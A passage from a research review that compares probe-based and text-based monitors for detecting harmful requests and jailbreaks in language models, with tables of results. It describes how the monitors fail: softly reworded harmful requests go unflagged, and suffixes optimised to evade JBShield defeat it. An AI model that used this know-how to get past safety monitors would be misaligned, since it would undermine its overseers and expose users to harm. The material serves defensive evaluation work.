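The study also reports a correlation of 0.94 between each persona's average position along the probe's direction and the persona's success rate. This is based on only six personas, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.99. Any probe that predicts individual attempts well should also produce a strong correlation across personas.

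The researchers then tested the probe on 15 role prompts that users had shared online. Success rates ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor. The probe's AUC fell to 0.890, while a probe trained and tested on the role prompts reached 0.943. The researchers acknowledge that the original probe may partly detect features specific to the persona prompts.

This is a useful test, but it changes only the system prompt, not the model or the attack. The results therefore support only the claim that, before this model replies to this attack, its hidden states contain a lot of information about whether the attack will work. They don't show that the same probe would predict the outcome of a different attack.

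### Harm detectors and the requests that models answer

A detector can be worse than chance at predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight tries, compared with 71 direct and 12 blunt versions.

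Karne compared three monitors that use the model's hidden states with four that use only the text. One of the hidden-state monitors, Latent Guard, uses the harmfulness score that Zhao and colleagues developed. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 benign chat prompts. The table gives the results for the indirect requests.

| Monitor | Input | AUC against benign prompts | Flagged when the model refused | Flagged when the model answered |
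|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hidden states | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Hidden states | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Hidden states | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |

The linear probe had an AUC of 0.91 but missed almost four in five of the requests that the model answered. The model answered about 26% of the indirect requests that the probe flagged and about 73% of those it did not flag, so a high probe score predicts a lower chance of compliance.

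The hidden states help to explain why. Karne measured the harmfulness reading in standard deviations above the average benign prompt. Depending on which of the three wordings was used, requests that the model answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5, and those it refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9. The refusal reading was also lower for the requests it answered. When softer wording lowers these readings, the model becomes more likely to answer, and a monitor based on them becomes less likely to flag the request.

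Combining monitors helped little. Of 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153. The best pair missed 108 when a flag from either monitor counted, but its false-positive rate was 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne set the false-positive rate to 1% for every pair, averaging the two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor in only one of 21 pairs.

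These requests were reworded, not wrapped in a suffix or template. The results may not apply to suffixes, which left the harmfulness reading high in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Karne also had two graders check the answers for harm, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests. Karne didn't test whether any monitor could predict the grades, so the third task remains open.

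The comparison doesn't include attention shares or logit margins. AUCs from other studies aren't comparable, because they come from different models and attacks. To compare the four readings fairly, a researcher would have to score them all on the same attempts, alongside a text-only classifier and the average success rates of each attack and request.

### Do probes detect harm or wording?

A text-only baseline is important because harmful and harmless datasets often use different words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mainly learn such surface patterns. Their probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets used in training, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

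The probes did badly on new datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on familiar data but detected only 29.0% of the harmful prompts from HarmBench and 41.7% of those from AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts while keeping the structure, for example turning a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified most of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased them, accuracy mostly recovered, rising from 21.0% to 98.0% for Llama on the prompts derived from HarmBench. The probes had evidently learned to associate the original phrasing with harm.

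The figures for new datasets are less conclusive because each measures accuracy on prompts of a single class at a fixed threshold. If a probe's scores are all lower on a new dataset, it can miss nearly all the harmful prompts and still rank them above harmless ones. An AUC would show whether the threshold is badly placed or the probe no longer distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones at all.

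Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used the XSTest benchmark, which pairs harmless questions with harmful ones that contain the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. This makes wording less informative about whether a question is harmful. Tsatsos held out each type of harmless prompt in turn, together with its harmful counterpart.

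On XSTest, the probes' AUCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher than those of the best text-only classifier, so the hidden states provided information that the classifier didn't get from the text. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, which supports a milder version of Wang and colleagues' argument.

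*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) makes a stronger case for probes. On Qwen3-14B, a harmfulness probe trained on templated dataset examples had an AUC of 0.959, compared with 0.971 for one trained on the model's own messages. The paper infers that the probes detect harmfulness rather than formatting. The similar scores suggest that message format matters little, but both probes could still rely on the vocabulary of harmful text.

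Probes seem to transfer better between related models than between datasets. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe can still work after such a rotation if prompts vary little along the component added by the rotation. The result doesn't extend to unrelated models, whose hidden states may have different dimensions.

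It is less clear whether a probe trained in one language works in another. Karne used only English, and Wang and colleagues used mainly English. Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, so their results don't show whether an English probe would work in Turkish.

### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield is a detector for the first task. It calculates a "toxic" score and a "jailbreak" score, each from a single layer, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported that in some settings no attacks succeeded against it.

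Attackers who know how a detector works can often make it less effective. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tested the JBShield detector on Llama-3-8B against suffixes designed to evade it. The jailbreak score flagged every suffix, but the toxic score flagged about 1% at most. JBShield detects an attack only when both scores flag it, so it missed almost all of them. In the most successful setting, 53.4% of the suffixes evaded detection and produced a harmful reply.

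Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), calculates the cosine between the refusal direction and the hidden state at the last five tokens in each of three layers (18, 25 and 32), which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to the average for harmless prompts and to the average for plain harmful prompts, and keeps the smaller one.

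Suppose there were only one cosine, averaging −0.3 for harmless prompts and 0.3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. A jailbreak with a cosine of 0 would be six standard deviations from each average. A detector that flags high refusal readings would miss it, while RTV would flag it as unlike either group. RTV would not flag an ordinary harmful request, because the model is expected to refuse it.

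In the real data, the median distance was 7.1 for the suffixes designed to evade JBShield and 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful prompts. RTV, which needed no jailbreaks for calibration, detected all 164 suffixes at a false-positive rate of 5% and 81.1% of them at 1%.

On standard attacks, RTV detected every prompt encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu, but it did worse than JBShield on three other attacks.

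| Attack | Caught by JBShield | Caught by RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

JBShield had an advantage here because it was calibrated on 30 examples of each attack and assumes the defender knows which attack to expect. RTV's poor result on PAIR fits Chua and colleagues' finding that PAIR can succeed without lowering the refusal projection.

Derya and Sunar also tested attacks designed to evade RTV. The best one succeeded 7% of the time and needed about 13 times as many optimisation steps as the attack on JBShield. RTV resisted these attacks much better than JBShield did, but other attackers may find more effective methods.

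RTV may respond to unusual text as well as to suppressed refusal. The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, so the test doesn't measure how often RTV would flag a harmless request that has a strange suffix or is written in Base64.

### Probes for monitoring Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research that informed the use of probes in public versions of Gemini. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Karne cites *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) as another example of probes in production.

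The simplest probe Kramár and colleagues tested scores every token and averages the scores. This works badly on long prompts because a harmful request can be a tiny share of the tokens averaged. A 100-token request in a million-token prompt is only 0.01% of them. The probe they selected takes a weighted average of the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same requests. These are research results, not error rates from the live service.

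| Test prompts | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attack requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
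| Long prompts containing an attack | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| New narrative jailbreaks | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

A false-positive rate of 0.7% can be too high when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the selected probe would raise about 70 false alarms for every real attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false positives on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks when setting the thresholds.

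The probes' main advantage is that they add very little computation, because they use hidden states that Gemini has already produced while processing the prompt. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier.

They also tested a cascade, which uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to a language model. One version had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

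These probes are trained on labels that describe the content of the request, not whether Gemini refuses it. Their training data contained no jailbreaks, so they can't have learned to treat a particular jailbreak format as a sign of attack. But the tests don't include harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers, so it is unclear how much the wrappers raise the score.

The last two rows of the table also differ in how the researchers chose the prompts. They made the known jailbreaks by applying existing methods to every short attack request in the test set, whether or not the result worked. For the narrative jailbreaks, an automated judge checked that the model's reply was harmful. The selected probe missed 2.41% of the known jailbreaks and 42.46% of the narrative ones. The narrative style may explain part of this difference, but the lower miss rate includes jailbreaks that might never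 have worked.
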